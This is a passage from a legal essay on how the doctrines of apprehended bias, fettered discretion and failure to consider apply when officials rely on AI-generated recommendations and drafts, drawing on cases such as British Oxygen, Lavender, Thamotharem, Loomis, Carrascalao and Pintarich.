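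Still, *Ebner* requires a logical connection between the alleged cause and a departure from the merits. If general psychology were enough to show that connection, every decision an officer made after reading an AI recommendation would be open to challenge, even if the officer had checked everything. A court would be very unlikely to accept that. Courts will probably also avoid general rulings on psychology where they can, as Justice Jagot did with the anchoring argument in *SunshineLoans*.

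The research is more useful when it explains specific facts. Suppose the officer could accept the draft with one click but had to write a justification to a manager before rejecting it. The experiment with 2,784 participants suggests that this effort would discourage corrections. If the officer also had a target of forty decisions a morning and could not see which complaints had influenced the recommendation, the observer would have several reasons to fear that *this* officer did not approach the answer with an open mind. The research would add almost nothing if the officer had written a page of notes and changed half the draft.

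### The grounds that Kazim and Tomlinson consider

Kazim and Tomlinson ask which grounds of judicial review in English law could deal with automation bias, but do not mention the bias rule. They suggest that an official who relies on a system's prompt and ignores everything else may have failed to take account of relevant considerations. Using an output for a purpose it was not designed for may involve an irrelevant consideration or an error of fact. An official who follows the system without thinking may have fettered their discretion. An official who relies on the system without learning enough about the facts may have breached the duty of inquiry, which requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to obtain the relevant information.

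They say their list may not be comprehensive, so the omission of the bias rule is not an argument against using it. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) similarly has headings for non-delegation and fettered discretion but none for the rule against bias. British public lawyers seem to think of automation bias mainly as a failure to exercise judgement.

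The grounds on Kazim and Tomlinson's list have a practical advantage. If a refusal ignores the applicant's clean record, a court can rule on that failure without deciding whether automation bias caused it. The case is much harder if the applicant has to prove automation bias itself, for example by showing that officials refuse everyone a system marks as high risk. Officials will rarely admit that they just do what the computer recommends, and Kazim and Tomlinson expect most of the evidence to be in data about patterns of decisions, which the government may not have collected or published.

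The bias rule could help an applicant with this problem of proof because it concerns appearances. An applicant who knows how the office used the drafts, but cannot prove that the officer relied on one, might still establish a reasonable fear of bias. Courts may be wary of this argument because it could let an applicant with insufficient evidence of reliance succeed by showing how things looked.

### No ruling on the question so far

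As of 5 December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether relying on an AI system's output created apprehended bias, though an unreported tribunal decision may exist. The early rulings on AI-written decisions were based on delegation and due process.

Such a case could easily arise. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports on a random sample of 502 American federal judges, of whom 112 responded. More than 60% of the respondents had used generative AI in their judicial work, though fewer than a quarter used it daily or weekly.

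The nearest judicial comment concerns one of those American judges, Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, who had discussed his use of AI in an interview. In February 2026, Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court addressed the interview in a footnote to an election law decision. According to Zeller in *AI Advisory*, the footnote questioned whether Rodriguez had used AI inappropriately in making his rulings. Jones acknowledged that it was unclear whether he had been discussing the case under appeal. She quoted a senator's statement that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", an objection closer to unlawful delegation than to bias.

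Rodriguez's own account shows why the order of events matters. Wu (2026) reports in The Washington Post that Rodriguez sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided on the judgment. That draft cannot have influenced the outcome he chose, though it may affect how he explains it. Before a hearing, however, he may ask AI to identify weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. A plaintiff alleging apprehended bias would do better to focus on that request, especially if Rodriguez had not asked the same question about the defendant.

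## When following a recommendation becomes a fettered discretion

Suppose the licensing officer writes on the file, "I would have renewed this one, but the system says refuse." The note would be strong evidence of fettered discretion, because the officer treated the recommendation as binding. It would also badly weaken a complaint of apprehended bias, because it shows that the officer favoured the applicant.

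In a complaint of fettering, the court asks whether the decision-maker in fact treated the choice as closed, not how the decision would appear to a fair-minded observer. The applicant must prove fettering on the balance of probabilities, which is harder than showing a reasonable apprehension of bias, but does not have to suggest that anyone was attached to a particular result.

Fettering also requires that the decision-maker have a discretion. If the licensing statute said that the authority *must* refuse anyone with three proven complaints, a system that counted them and recommended refusal at three would not take any choice away from the officer. The problem arises when the statute says that the authority *may* refuse.

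### Policies and people with something new to say

Officials who decide thousands of similar cases need policies, and the courts have long allowed them. The leading English case is the House of Lords' decision in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), which built on *R v Port of London Authority, ex parte Kynoch* (1919).

Kynoch owned land beside the Thames and needed the Port of London Authority's permission to build a deep-water wharf there. The Authority refused because Parliament had given it the task of providing such facilities itself. The court let the refusal stand because the Authority had fully considered the application on its merits. Lord Justice Bankes said that a body may adopt a policy, tell applicants what it is, and apply it after hearing them unless their case is exceptional, but that it may not resolve to refuse to hear any application of a particular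 type.

A 1966 statute said the Board of Trade "may" make grants towards new industrial plant, but the Board had a rule against paying for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million in three years on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. Lord Reid saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. He thought a large ministry would almost certainly develop a policy precise enough to be called a rule, and that it could do so as long as it was always willing to listen to "anyone with something new to say", though it did not have to hold an oral hearing.

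The company lost on this point because Lord Reid was satisfied that officials had carefully considered everything it had to say and would continue to do so. The Board had written that it would "feel bound to refuse" grants for equipment used mainly in distribution, which sounds like an admission of fettering, but an isolated phrase in a letter matters less than whether officials considered the applicant's arguments.

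In the licensing example, the authority could adopt a policy of refusing applicants with several recent complaints. It would still have to consider an applicant's evidence that two of the complaints were about a different business with a similar name, because that is new information about whether the policy applies to the applicant.

### A minister who let another minister decide

A decision-maker can also fetter a discretion by following someone else's view as if it were an order. Lawyers call this acting under dictation, and the usual English example is *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970).

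A company called Lavender wanted to dig sand and gravel from good farmland. The local planning authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the Minister of Housing, who had the power to decide. The Minister of Agriculture objected to the loss of the land. In the decision letter, the housing minister explained that his policy was not to release such land for digging if the agriculture minister opposed it. The agriculture minister was still opposed, so the appeal failed.

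Mr Justice Willis quashed the decision. The housing minister was entitled to have a policy of protecting farmland and to give the agriculture minister's objection great weight. But he had made that objection decisive, so the agriculture minister, who had no power to decide planning appeals, had in effect decided this one. The judge treated the error as both a fetter and an improper delegation. The two grounds often overlap when a decision-maker's rule is to do what someone else says.

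An office that tells its staff never to renew a licence unless the AI system recommends renewal has given the system the same veto. The office's position would, if anything, be weaker than the housing minister's, because the agriculture minister was at least a member of the government and responsible for farmland.

Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender* to support their suggestion that officials may fetter their discretion by following an automated prompt without thinking. The case fits an office rule better than an individual's habit. The housing minister stated his rule in the decision letter, so his reason for refusing was clear. An officer who falls into the habit of agreeing with a tool leaves no such statement, and may sincerely deny having felt bound. When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023, the courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

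### Guidelines that officials feel bound to follow

Most pressure on officials is milder than a veto. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Minister of Citizenship and Immigration v. Daniel Thamotharem* (2007) concerned a guideline on how members of Canada's refugee board should run hearings. Under the guideline, a refugee protection officer employed by the board, or the member if no officer was present, would normally question the claimant before the claimant's lawyer did. Members could change the order in "exceptional circumstances".

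Thamotharem, a Tamil from Sri Lanka, lost his refugee claim after a hearing conducted in this order. He argued that the guideline fettered the members' discretion. One Federal Court judge agreed, but another, in a parallel case, did not. The second judge had seen some forty decisions and transcript excerpts showing that members were willing to make exceptions.

The appeal court upheld the guideline. Justice Evans explained that guidelines may influence decision-makers and describe what they will normally do, as long as decision-makers have a real possibility of deciding otherwise. A decision can be challenged if the decision-maker relied only on the guideline's mandatory wording despite a request to depart from it on the facts. To tell a guideline from a binding rule, he drew on three criteria from *Ainsley*, an Ontario case about a securities regulator's policy on selling penny stocks: the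 wording, the practical effect of not complying, and what the agency and its staff expected to happen. The Ontario court had struck that policy down because it was as detailed as a statute and enforcement staff treated it like one.

Donald Galloway, a former board member, gave evidence that members would feel constrained by the guideline. The court gave this little weight because he had not based it on what members actually did. There was evidence that the board monitored departures, but only through an information sheet that members completed voluntarily and irregularly, and nobody had threatened a member with a sanction. Evans also saw nothing wrong with expecting members to explain in their reasons why a case was exceptional, since this discouraged arbitrary departures and helped the board work out what "exceptional" meant.

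A lawful guideline can still produce an unlawful decision. In another case, *Baskaran*, a member wrongly believed that he had no power to change the order of questioning, and the government agreed that the decision should be set aside. The guideline remained valid because one member's mistake did not make it binding on the others. Justice Sharlow, who agreed with the result in *Thamotharem*, suggested that a claimant in Baskaran's position might have to show that the member refused a request to change the order and would have granted it but for the guideline. In December 2007 the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the application for a further appeal (*Daniel Thamotharem v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration*, 2007).

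Sharlow's conditions would be hard for someone challenging an AI recommendation to meet. The refugee board published its guideline, so claimants' lawyers knew what to ask for. The licensing applicant does not know that a recommendation exists, so they cannot ask the officer to depart from it. A court should treat the applicant's answer to the complaints as a sufficient request, because by answering them the applicant is asking the officer to decide the case on its own facts.

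### When a score works as an unwritten policy

An AI system may have no wording for a court to examine. Evans thought that a guideline's wording was likely to matter more than its effect, because it is hard to predict how a large number of decision-makers will apply it. The licensing officer may see only a number, a proposed result and two buttons. The other *Ainsley* criteria then matter more, and a court would have to look at what happens to an officer who disagrees and what managers expect. (Visa applicants in Canada have made fettering claims about the Chinook tool.)

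Suppose the authority tells officers to refuse anyone who scores above 70. *British Oxygen* shows that a fixed threshold, such as the £25 in that case, is not unlawful in itself. But the company knew the rule and what its cylinders cost, and could argue that the Board should make an exception for bulk purchases. An applicant who scores 71 may not know what the score measures, and so cannot tell what would count as something new. The authority could keep the threshold lawful by telling the applicant the main reasons for the score and letting officers renew despite it. If the software removed the "renew" option above 70, no officer could act on anything the applicant said.

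Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, describes rule-based algorithms as "innately rigid", with discretion impossible by design. That is true of the program, but the officials who use it may still have discretion. A rule that excluded every item costing less than £25 was also rigid, but it was lawful because officials could still consider an exception.

The group's main example is a Home Office machine-learning tool that sorts couples who plan to marry and decides which ones officials should investigate for a sham marriage. It gave some couples a red rating. An internal equality assessment seemed to indicate that officials did not manually review every red rating before an investigation began. The Home Office later told the Public Law Project, a charity that had pursued the matter for years, that manual review had been compulsory since at least the end of 2021. If red ratings used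 to lead straight to an investigation, they worked as a binding rule at that stage. Couples could still make their case during the investigation, so the effect on the final decision would have been less clear.

A target for agreement is more suspect than a threshold. Suppose managers expect officers to accept 95% of recommendations and mention the figure in annual appraisals. Nobody has ordered an officer to accept any particular draft, but an officer who is close to falling below 95% has a reason unrelated to the applicant to accept the next one. That pressure is much closer to the sanction that was missing in *Thamotharem*. A target for the *number* of decisions is different, because an officer can meet it by accepting or rejecting drafts. But it becomes a target for agreement in practice if rejecting a draft takes twenty minutes and accepting it takes one.

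Some offices may let an officer accept a recommendation alone but require a supervisor's approval to reject it. If the statute gives the decision to the authority as a whole, the supervisor can lawfully take part, and a second opinion on unusual cases is sensible management. If the statute names the officer, the arrangement is harder to defend, because an officer who receives a recommendation to refuse can refuse alone but must ask permission to renew. Much would depend on how supervisors handled these requests. The officer would still have a choice if supervisors read the file and usually agreed, but not if a supervisor simply replied that the office follows the system, and that reply would be the applicant's best evidence that the discretion was fettered.

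Entering the applicant's answer into the system and following its next recommendation would not solve the problem. The new material may then have affected the recommendation, but the person with the legal power to choose still has not considered it.

### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends people for immigration action. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year making freedom-of-information requests and complained to the regulator before the department released some of the tool's training materials and user guides, partly blacked out.

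According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, documents show that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that these features push officials, who already face targets and backlogs, towards accepting recommendations.

According to the *Decision notice* (2024) of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information, the Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject any they consider inappropriate, and that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections. After a recommendation is accepted, an official must still enter the action in the main casework system for it to happen. A person reviews every recommendation where the department makes a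 decision affecting an irregular migrant.

The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. Privacy International found references in the training materials to bail conditions, deportations and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers European citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit. The Home Office replied that the tool does not recommend whether to grant or refuse an application or bail, and only suggests which case an official should take up next. It also said that IPIC is "not trained" and works from business rules, which include or exclude records on set conditions. On that description, IPIC is closer to a sorting program than a language model, although Privacy International calls it an AI tool.

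The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's account and did not agree that the training guide showed a wider use. But he was deciding whether the department could keep the remaining details secret, and he ruled that it could. He did not decide whether officials had fettered their discretion, and no court appears to have done so.

Anyone claiming that a discretion was fettered would first have to identify a choice that the law requires an official to make. If IPIC only puts cases in order, an official who works down the list has probably not fettered any important discretion, because people rarely have a legal right to a particular place in a queue. The claim would be much stronger if officials treated an accepted recommendation as settling whether someone should be deported or made to wear an electronic tag.

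*Thamotharem* supports the Home Office on the unequal effort of accepting and rejecting a recommendation. The refugee board also expected an explanation only from members who departed from the standard practice, and the court thought this served consistency. The encouragement to reject recommendations and the absence of targets would also help the Home Office, since they bear on the wording of the instructions and the expectations of staff.

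The refugee guideline, however, governed the order of questions at a hearing, whereas IPIC picks out people for possible enforcement. The board's guideline was also public, and claimants could apply in advance for an exception. According to Privacy International, migrants are not told that IPIC has recommended them for anything, so they cannot point out a mistake. The group says that thousands of people have already had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status on their records. Officials who discover such a mistake have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection, although after accepting a recommendation they could still decline to enter the action in the casework system.

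Privacy International asks what would stop officials from rubber-stamping recommendations when accepting is so much easier than rejecting. This is a fair question about the design, but unequal effort alone is weak evidence of a fetter. An official who accepts a recommendation to avoid typing an explanation still knows that rejection is possible. That official has rubber-stamped the recommendation and neglected the case, and the time spent on each file would be better evidence of that. The unequal effort would support a claim of fettering if the explanation had to satisfy a manager who almost never accepted one, because officials would then learn that rejection was not a real option.

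Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, sent to the ICO in August 2025, covers both IPIC and a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring. It challenges the processing of migrants' personal data, so a ruling in the group's favour would not necessarily show that officials had fettered their discretion.

### *Loomis* and the score that may not decide

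American courts reached a similar rule on different grounds. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered a risk score called COMPAS, which a private company had developed to predict reoffending. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. COMPAS rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

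Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. He could not test its accuracy because the company kept the formula secret, and he said that a score based on groups of offenders deprived him of an individual sentence. The court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score must not be the deciding factor, and the judge must explain which independent factors support the sentence. The court also required the reports that judges receive before sentencing to include written warnings about the tool's limitations.

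This ruling concerned due process and did not apply the common-law rule against fettering. But its limit is close to the one in *Lavender*, since the score may be given considerable weight as long as the judge still makes the decision. Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result, clarified that judges could *consider* the score but not *rely* on it. That distinction is difficult to apply when a judge finds the score persuasive.

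The requirement to give independent reasons is also easier to satisfy than it looks. The judge who sentenced Loomis said afterwards that the score had only corroborated his own view and that he would have passed the same sentence without it. Judges can nearly always find something else in a criminal record to justify a prison sentence, and may sincerely believe it would have been enough. An AI draft makes this problem worse, because the system can supply the independent reasons as well as the recommendation.

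The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. Some later rulings on risk tools focused on disclosure and accuracy rather than how much weight a judge had given the score. In *State v Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a defendant was entitled to see the full risk assessment the judge had used to set his probation terms. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *Ewert v Canada* (2018) that the prison service had breached its statutory duty by using risk tools without checking that they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners.

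### Consistency and good advice

A licensing authority can fairly reply to much of this that similar applicants should receive similar treatment, and that a common recommendation helps a large staff provide it. Evans called such consistency fundamental to the idea of justice. Before the refugee board issued its guideline, the claimant's lawyer usually asked the first questions in Toronto, while the board usually did so in Montreal and Ottawa. It is hard to see why a claimant's procedure should depend on the city. Licence renewals may likewise depend on whether the officer is strict or lenient, and an officer who ignores the AI system may only be replacing its recommendation with a personal preference.

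Houle, in *Thamotharem and Guideline 7 of the IRB*, argues that courts should not apply the fettering doctrine to procedural guidelines as they have, because the doctrine rests on a misunderstanding of what rules and guidelines are. In her view, the refugee board's guideline on the order of questioning did not in itself impede members' ability to decide. Her argument is less persuasive for a recommendation to refuse a licence, which concerns the result itself.

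Consistency is a good reason to have a common starting point, but it does not justify ignoring how one case differs from the rest. If the system cannot tell apart two businesses with similar names, officers who always follow it will unjustly treat the wrongly accused applicant like the others. A language model may not even be consistent, because it can generate different recommendations from the same file on different days. An applicant can argue against a written policy because somebody chose it for reasons, and Lord Reid thought that an authority might sometimes have to listen to a substantial argument for changing its policy. Such an argument is much harder to make against a score that nobody in the office can explain.

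The authority is also right that following good advice does not fetter a discretion. In *Hot Holdings* the mines minister considered his department's advice and then followed it, and rejecting it would not have made him any freer. An officer who has never rejected a draft may have checked them all and found them sound. A court would still want to hear what that officer thought would happen if they rejected one.

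## When approval becomes a rubber stamp

When an officer approves a draft without looking at the case, the complaint is that the officer signed the decision but did not make it. This complaint can apply even if the officer does not feel bound by the draft and has no view of the applicant. Most of the case law concerns ministers and boards, who sign many documents that other people wrote, and judges have had to decide how much of the work a decision-maker may leave to others.

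### Help that the law allows

Ministers cannot personally make every decision that Parliament gives them, as the English Court of Appeal accepted in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). An official had requisitioned a food company's factory during the war, and the company complained that the responsible minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene held that officials normally exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name, and that the minister answers to Parliament for choosing suitable people. In law, the official's decision is the minister's own, so the minister has not delegated anything.

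The *Carltona* principle fits an AI system poorly because Lord Greene was talking about responsible officials, senior enough for the work they did. The principle widens the group of people who may consider a case on the minister's behalf, but one of them must still consider it.

Ministers who do decide personally may still rely on their staff to read for them. *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986) concerned a proposed grant to Aboriginal owners of land in the Northern Territory where a mining company had a uranium deposit. The commissioner who recommended the grant had misunderstood where the deposit lay, partly because the company had been secretive about it. The company later wrote to the government to correct him, but the department's briefing to the minister who made the decision did not mention the correction.

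The High Court of Australia ruled against the minister. Chief Justice Gibbs thought the minister could rely on a departmental summary instead of reading all the papers himself. But the summary had to include every material fact that the minister was legally bound to consider, unless the fact was insignificant. If it left out such a fact, the minister had failed to consider it, however carefully he had read the summary.

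This is the simplest legal answer to a defective AI summary. Suppose the licensing statute requires the officer to consider an applicant's record, and the summary leaves out the applicant's ten years without a complaint. An officer who relies entirely on that summary has made the same mistake as the minister, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

### Adopting someone else's report

The case closest to an officer approving a draft recommendation comes from the New Zealand dairy industry, where a marketing board had the power to decide which dairy company farmers in an area had to supply. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Board Milk Supply Decision Upheld*, the board ordered 92 farmers around Ruawai to send their milk to the local co-operative, and a judge dismissed a challenge to the order.

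In *Jeffs and Others v New Zealand Dairy Production Marketing Board and Others* (1966), the farmers won on appeal to the Privy Council, which quashed the board's order. A committee had held a hearing, taken evidence and sent the board a written report with recommendations. The report did not set out the evidence, and the board adopted the recommendations without seeing it. The board could have asked someone else to hear the witnesses, and an accurate summary of what they said might have been enough. But the board could not tell whether the evidence supported the committee's conclusions.

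The farmers had also argued that the board's financial interest in the outcome disqualified it for bias. That argument failed because the statute gave zoning decisions to the board despite its interest. The board still lost, because it had not considered what the farmers had to say.

A draft refusal with reasons can leave an officer in the same position as the board. If the draft states that "the complaints are substantiated" and the officer reads nothing else, the officer has a conclusion without the material behind it. Unlike the board, which did not have the evidence in front of it, the officer can easily open the complaints and the answer, but this access helps the authority only if the officer used it.

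English homelessness cases raise the same problem with outside consultants. In *Shala v Birmingham City Council* (2007), a woman with a mental illness asked the council for housing and sent in reports from doctors who had treated her. The council obtained comments from its medical adviser, who was not a psychiatrist and had not examined her, and its reviewing officer relied on them to decide against her. The Court of Appeal quashed the decision. Lord Justice Sedley thought it proper for a council to take medical advice, but the adviser's job was to help the officer understand and evaluate the medical evidence. Comments based only on documents could not ordinarily count as expert evidence of the patient's condition.

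An AI system also works only from the papers, and an officer may be tempted to treat its output as a second opinion equal to the applicant's evidence. *Shala* suggests that the officer may use the draft to find weak points in the applicant's answer, but must then decide whether they really are weak.

### "The one who decides must hear"

The best-known statement of the principle is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and arguments, and that all he knew about the proceedings came from talking to his employees. A lower court struck out these allegations, but Chief Justice Hughes held that the agencies were entitled to a ruling on them, because "the one who decides must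 hear". An examiner could still take the evidence and staff could sift it, provided that the person who decided then considered it.

Schumacher (2026) has already applied the principle to AI in *He Who Decides Must Hear*, a note named after it. The note discusses *ARIHQ*, in which a Quebec court quashed an arbitration award because AI had generated significant portions of it.

The livestock case went back to the lower court, where the Secretary testified frankly. He had dipped into the enormous record from time to time, taken the agencies' written arguments home and read them, and discussed the proposed findings with his officials. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether this was enough and declared the order void because the agencies had not received the full hearing that the statute required. The officials who had argued the case against the agencies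 had also prepared the findings, and the agencies never had a proper chance to learn the government's claims and reply to them. A licensing authority that keeps its draft refusal from the applicant should find the 1938 ruling more worrying than anything in the 1936 one.

By the time the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his staff. Justice Frankfurter thought this should never have happened, because a court would not examine a judge about how he reached a judgment, and administrators deserved the same respect. The agencies also alleged bias, because the Secretary had attacked the 1938 ruling in a letter to a newspaper. The court held that expressing strong views did not disqualify him.

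Under the two *Morgan* principles, an American official must consider the evidence, but the person affected can seldom question the official about whether they did. Later cases allow such questions after a strong showing of bad faith. If the same approach applied to the licensing officer, the applicant would have to prove rubber-stamping from the paperwork and the time the officer took.

### Decisions that a minister must make personally

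*Tickner v Chapman* (1995) arose from a plan to build a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. Robert Tickner, the minister for Aboriginal affairs, could protect the site if it had special significance for Aboriginal people, but the statute first required him to consider a report and the representations attached to it. Some attachments were in sealed envelopes for women only, because they described women's secret traditions. Tickner respected the restriction and had a female staff member read them instead. He then made an order that stopped the bridge.

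The Full Federal Court held the order invalid because the minister, though his motive was decent, had not considered all the representations himself. Chief Justice Black thought Parliament had required the minister's personal attention because a declaration could seriously harm other people's interests. He described considering a document as "an active intellectual process" directed at it. Justice Burchett, citing *Jeffs* as a comparison, allowed the minister to have help in finding out what the papers contained, but not to rely on someone else's assessment of their worth. Justice Kiefel went further and thought a summary of the representations would not be enough, since the minister would then be considering "someone else's view of them".

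A year later the same court decided a similar case, known as *Douglas* after two of the objectors, about a site in Western Australia. Reading the representations would have taken some days. An adviser had worked through one set over Easter, but there was no evidence that the minister had been in the office where the representations were kept until the day before he made his declaration. The adviser testified that the minister normally read everything. The court was not persuaded, and upheld the finding that the minister had not considered the representations.

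Few statutes require as much of a licensing officer as this one required of Tickner. An officer with an express duty to "consider the applicant's representations" would be close to his position, while one with a general power to renew or refuse would have more room to rely on summaries. Burchett's distinction is useful even under a general power. A system that lists the points in the applicant's answer helps the officer find out what the applicant wrote, but one that labels the answer "unpersuasive" has assessed its worth, and the officer still has to make that assessment.

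### Two visas in 43 minutes

Time was the deciding factor in the Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017). The immigration minister had cancelled the visas of two men, Taulahi and Carrascalao, who had lived in Australia since childhood and had past links to motorcycle gangs. At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, a court set aside the cancellations and ordered the men's immediate release from detention. The department had expected to lose and had planned for the minister to cancel the visas again that evening, before the men left detention.

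| | Taulahi | Carrascalao |
|---|---|---|
| Total material for the minister | about 330 pages | about 370 pages |
| Department's submission, within that total | 13 pages | 9 pages |
| Draft reasons, within that total | 9 pages | 10 pages |
| Email reached the minister's office | 7:43 pm | 7:37 pm |
| Minister cancelled the visa | 8:18 pm | 8:25 pm |

At 7:49 pm a member of the minister's staff texted the department, "I should have it sorted in 40 min". The department corrected some typing errors in Carrascalao's papers and sent them again at 8:08 pm. The minister signed both sets of draft reasons without changing a word.

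After allowing five minutes for printing, the judges calculated that the minister had at most 43 minutes for both cases, or less than four seconds for each of the 700 pages. They accepted that he could rely on accurate and reasonably full summaries instead of reading every page, and that he had dealt with both men some months before. But he still had to understand the department's submissions, decide whether to look at the attachments, and check the reasons he was signing. Those documents alone came to 41 pages, which left him about a minute a page and no time to think about the result. The court held that 43 minutes was not enough for an active intellectual process, and set both cancellations aside.

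The draft reasons did not help the minister, although they stated repeatedly that he had "considered", "noted" or "accepted" various matters and had given full consideration to all the information. The Federal Court of Australia read each of these words as describing a state of mind rather than as a formula, and forming so many states of mind would have taken far longer than he had. He may have believed what he signed, but he still lacked the time to do what it described. Neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence, so the judges were more confident in drawing the inference against him. Australian practice differs from Frankfurter's here. An Australian court may not force a minister to explain how he thought, but it can hold his silence against him when other evidence already suggests neglect.

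The statute excluded natural justice, so the minister did not have to warn the men or hear from them, and their lawyers accepted that they could not complain of procedural unfairness. That makes *Carrascalao* unusually clear authority that failing to consider a case is a separate ground from bias. The exclusion even counted against the minister, because people with no right to be heard depended more on his care.

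The men lost on some points. Taulahi's lawyers had emailed arguments to general departmental addresses at 6:12 pm, and nobody noticed them until the next morning. The court held that the minister had no duty to consider unsolicited material that arrived after office hours without his knowledge. The licensing applicant is in a stronger position because applicants have a right to answer the complaints, so the authority can't use an unread inbox as an excuse. Carrascalao's lawyers had sent a short set of papers, which the department had both summarised and attached, and the judges would not infer that the minister had ignored them.

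They also placed limits on the use of summaries, and these limits apply well to AI. A materially deficient summary can suggest that the decision-maker did not do the job properly. Summarising an argument is riskier than summarising a fact, because the argument may lose its force. If a summary includes an instruction to read the original, the decision-maker can't safely rely on the summary alone. Many AI tools display a warning that users must check the output against the source documents. An authority may have added the warning to protect itself, but an applicant could use it to argue that the officer knew the draft was not enough.

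Donnelly (2018) agrees that the minister failed to consider the cases properly, but finds a paradox in the judgment. The court showed that he had not actively thought about the cancellations as a whole, yet went to some lengths to show that he had done so on a narrower point. The criticism has force. On a different ground, the judges relied on a sentence in the signed reasons as evidence that the minister had considered whether to act without giving notice. It is odd to treat that sentence as a record of his thinking if he had no time to engage with the reasons. A court could make the same mistake if it read AI-written reasons one paragraph at a time and found that each relevant issue had received attention.

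### Why there is no fixed number of minutes

The judges stressed that each case depends on its facts, that the person challenging the decision must prove the failure, and that they would not find one without clear evidence, so 43 minutes should not be treated as a threshold. Later cases confirm this. In *Chetcuti* (2019), the Federal Court of Australia quashed a visa cancellation after the visa holder argued that the minister had spent no more than 11 minutes on the material. The minister then cancelled the visa again, this time spending about an hour on the decision. Chetcuti challenged the second cancellation in the same court in 2020, pointing to errors in the reasons as well as the time taken, but lost.

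The time given to a decision is evidence of whether it was properly considered only when judged against the task. In *Parramatta City Council v Hale* (1982), an Australian court found that a council had failed to consider matters relevant to a development because some members received late changes to the proposed conditions without enough time or help to understand them. The amount of paper was not the problem, and a single new paragraph can take longer to understand than fifty pages of familiar policy.

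### Sixty files in a day

Suppose the licensing authority expects each officer to complete 60 files in a 7.5-hour day. That is 7.5 minutes a file, with no allowance for breaks, telephone calls or computer delays. An officer who reads 250 words a minute could read about 1,900 words in that time, or roughly four pages, and would have no time left to decide.

If the average file contains 40 pages, the officer cannot have read most of it. A court could then give little weight to a standard statement in every letter that the officer had "carefully considered all the material". The authority would also be under pressure to explain what its officers do. If it said they read only the AI draft, the applicant would have a strong case under *Jeffs*.

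But the average does not show how long the officer spent on this applicant. Fifty straightforward renewals at three minutes each would take 150 minutes, which leaves half an hour for each of the other ten. An office average is much weaker evidence than the judges had in *Carrascalao*, where they knew the times of the emails and the signatures for two identified decisions. A short time also does not prove neglect if the file is short. Seven and a half minutes may be enough for one complaint, a half-page answer and a clean record. The officer may also have read the complaints the week before.

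The arithmetic is even less useful for proving bias, because a hurried officer may have no leaning, and an officer determined to refuse may spend an hour looking for reasons to justify the refusal.

When officers use AI, the time they spend on each file may mislead a court. Seven and a half minutes would once have been implausibly short for an officer who had to both decide on a refusal and write it. If a system writes the refusal, the officer can spend all of that time on the file, and may read more of it than before. An authority can fairly argue this if it let officers use the time saved for reading, but the argument is much less convincing if it raised the daily target from 20 files to 60 as soon as the system arrived.

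### Does a decision need a human mind?

If the officer approves a refusal without any thought, it may seem doubtful that the officer has made a decision. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which involved a computer-generated tax letter, is relevant here, although in that case the taxpayer wanted the letter to count as a decision.

Joseph Pintarich owed about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest. An official discussed payment with both of them, then typed some details into a template, and the computer system produced a letter. The letter contained an offer to accept $839,115.43 by the end of January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest. The official did not read the letter before it went out. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while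 the request about interest was still under review, and wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so much. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him he still owed the interest.

All three judges agreed that the letter would naturally be read to mean that the payment would settle everything, but two of them still ruled for the tax office. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority required a valid decision to involve both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was the outward sign, but no official had reached any conclusion about waiving the interest. The majority accepted that this might look unfair and make official letters less reliable, but thought such a mix-up unlikely to happen often.

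Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that a decision usually involves a mental process, but thought this might soon be "an artefact of the past", since departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the normal practices of the office and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. The official had authority, was dealing with Pintarich's request and deliberately had the letter sent. Kerr compared him to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs it without reading it. An agency should not be able to disown such a letter because its official had privately intended something else.

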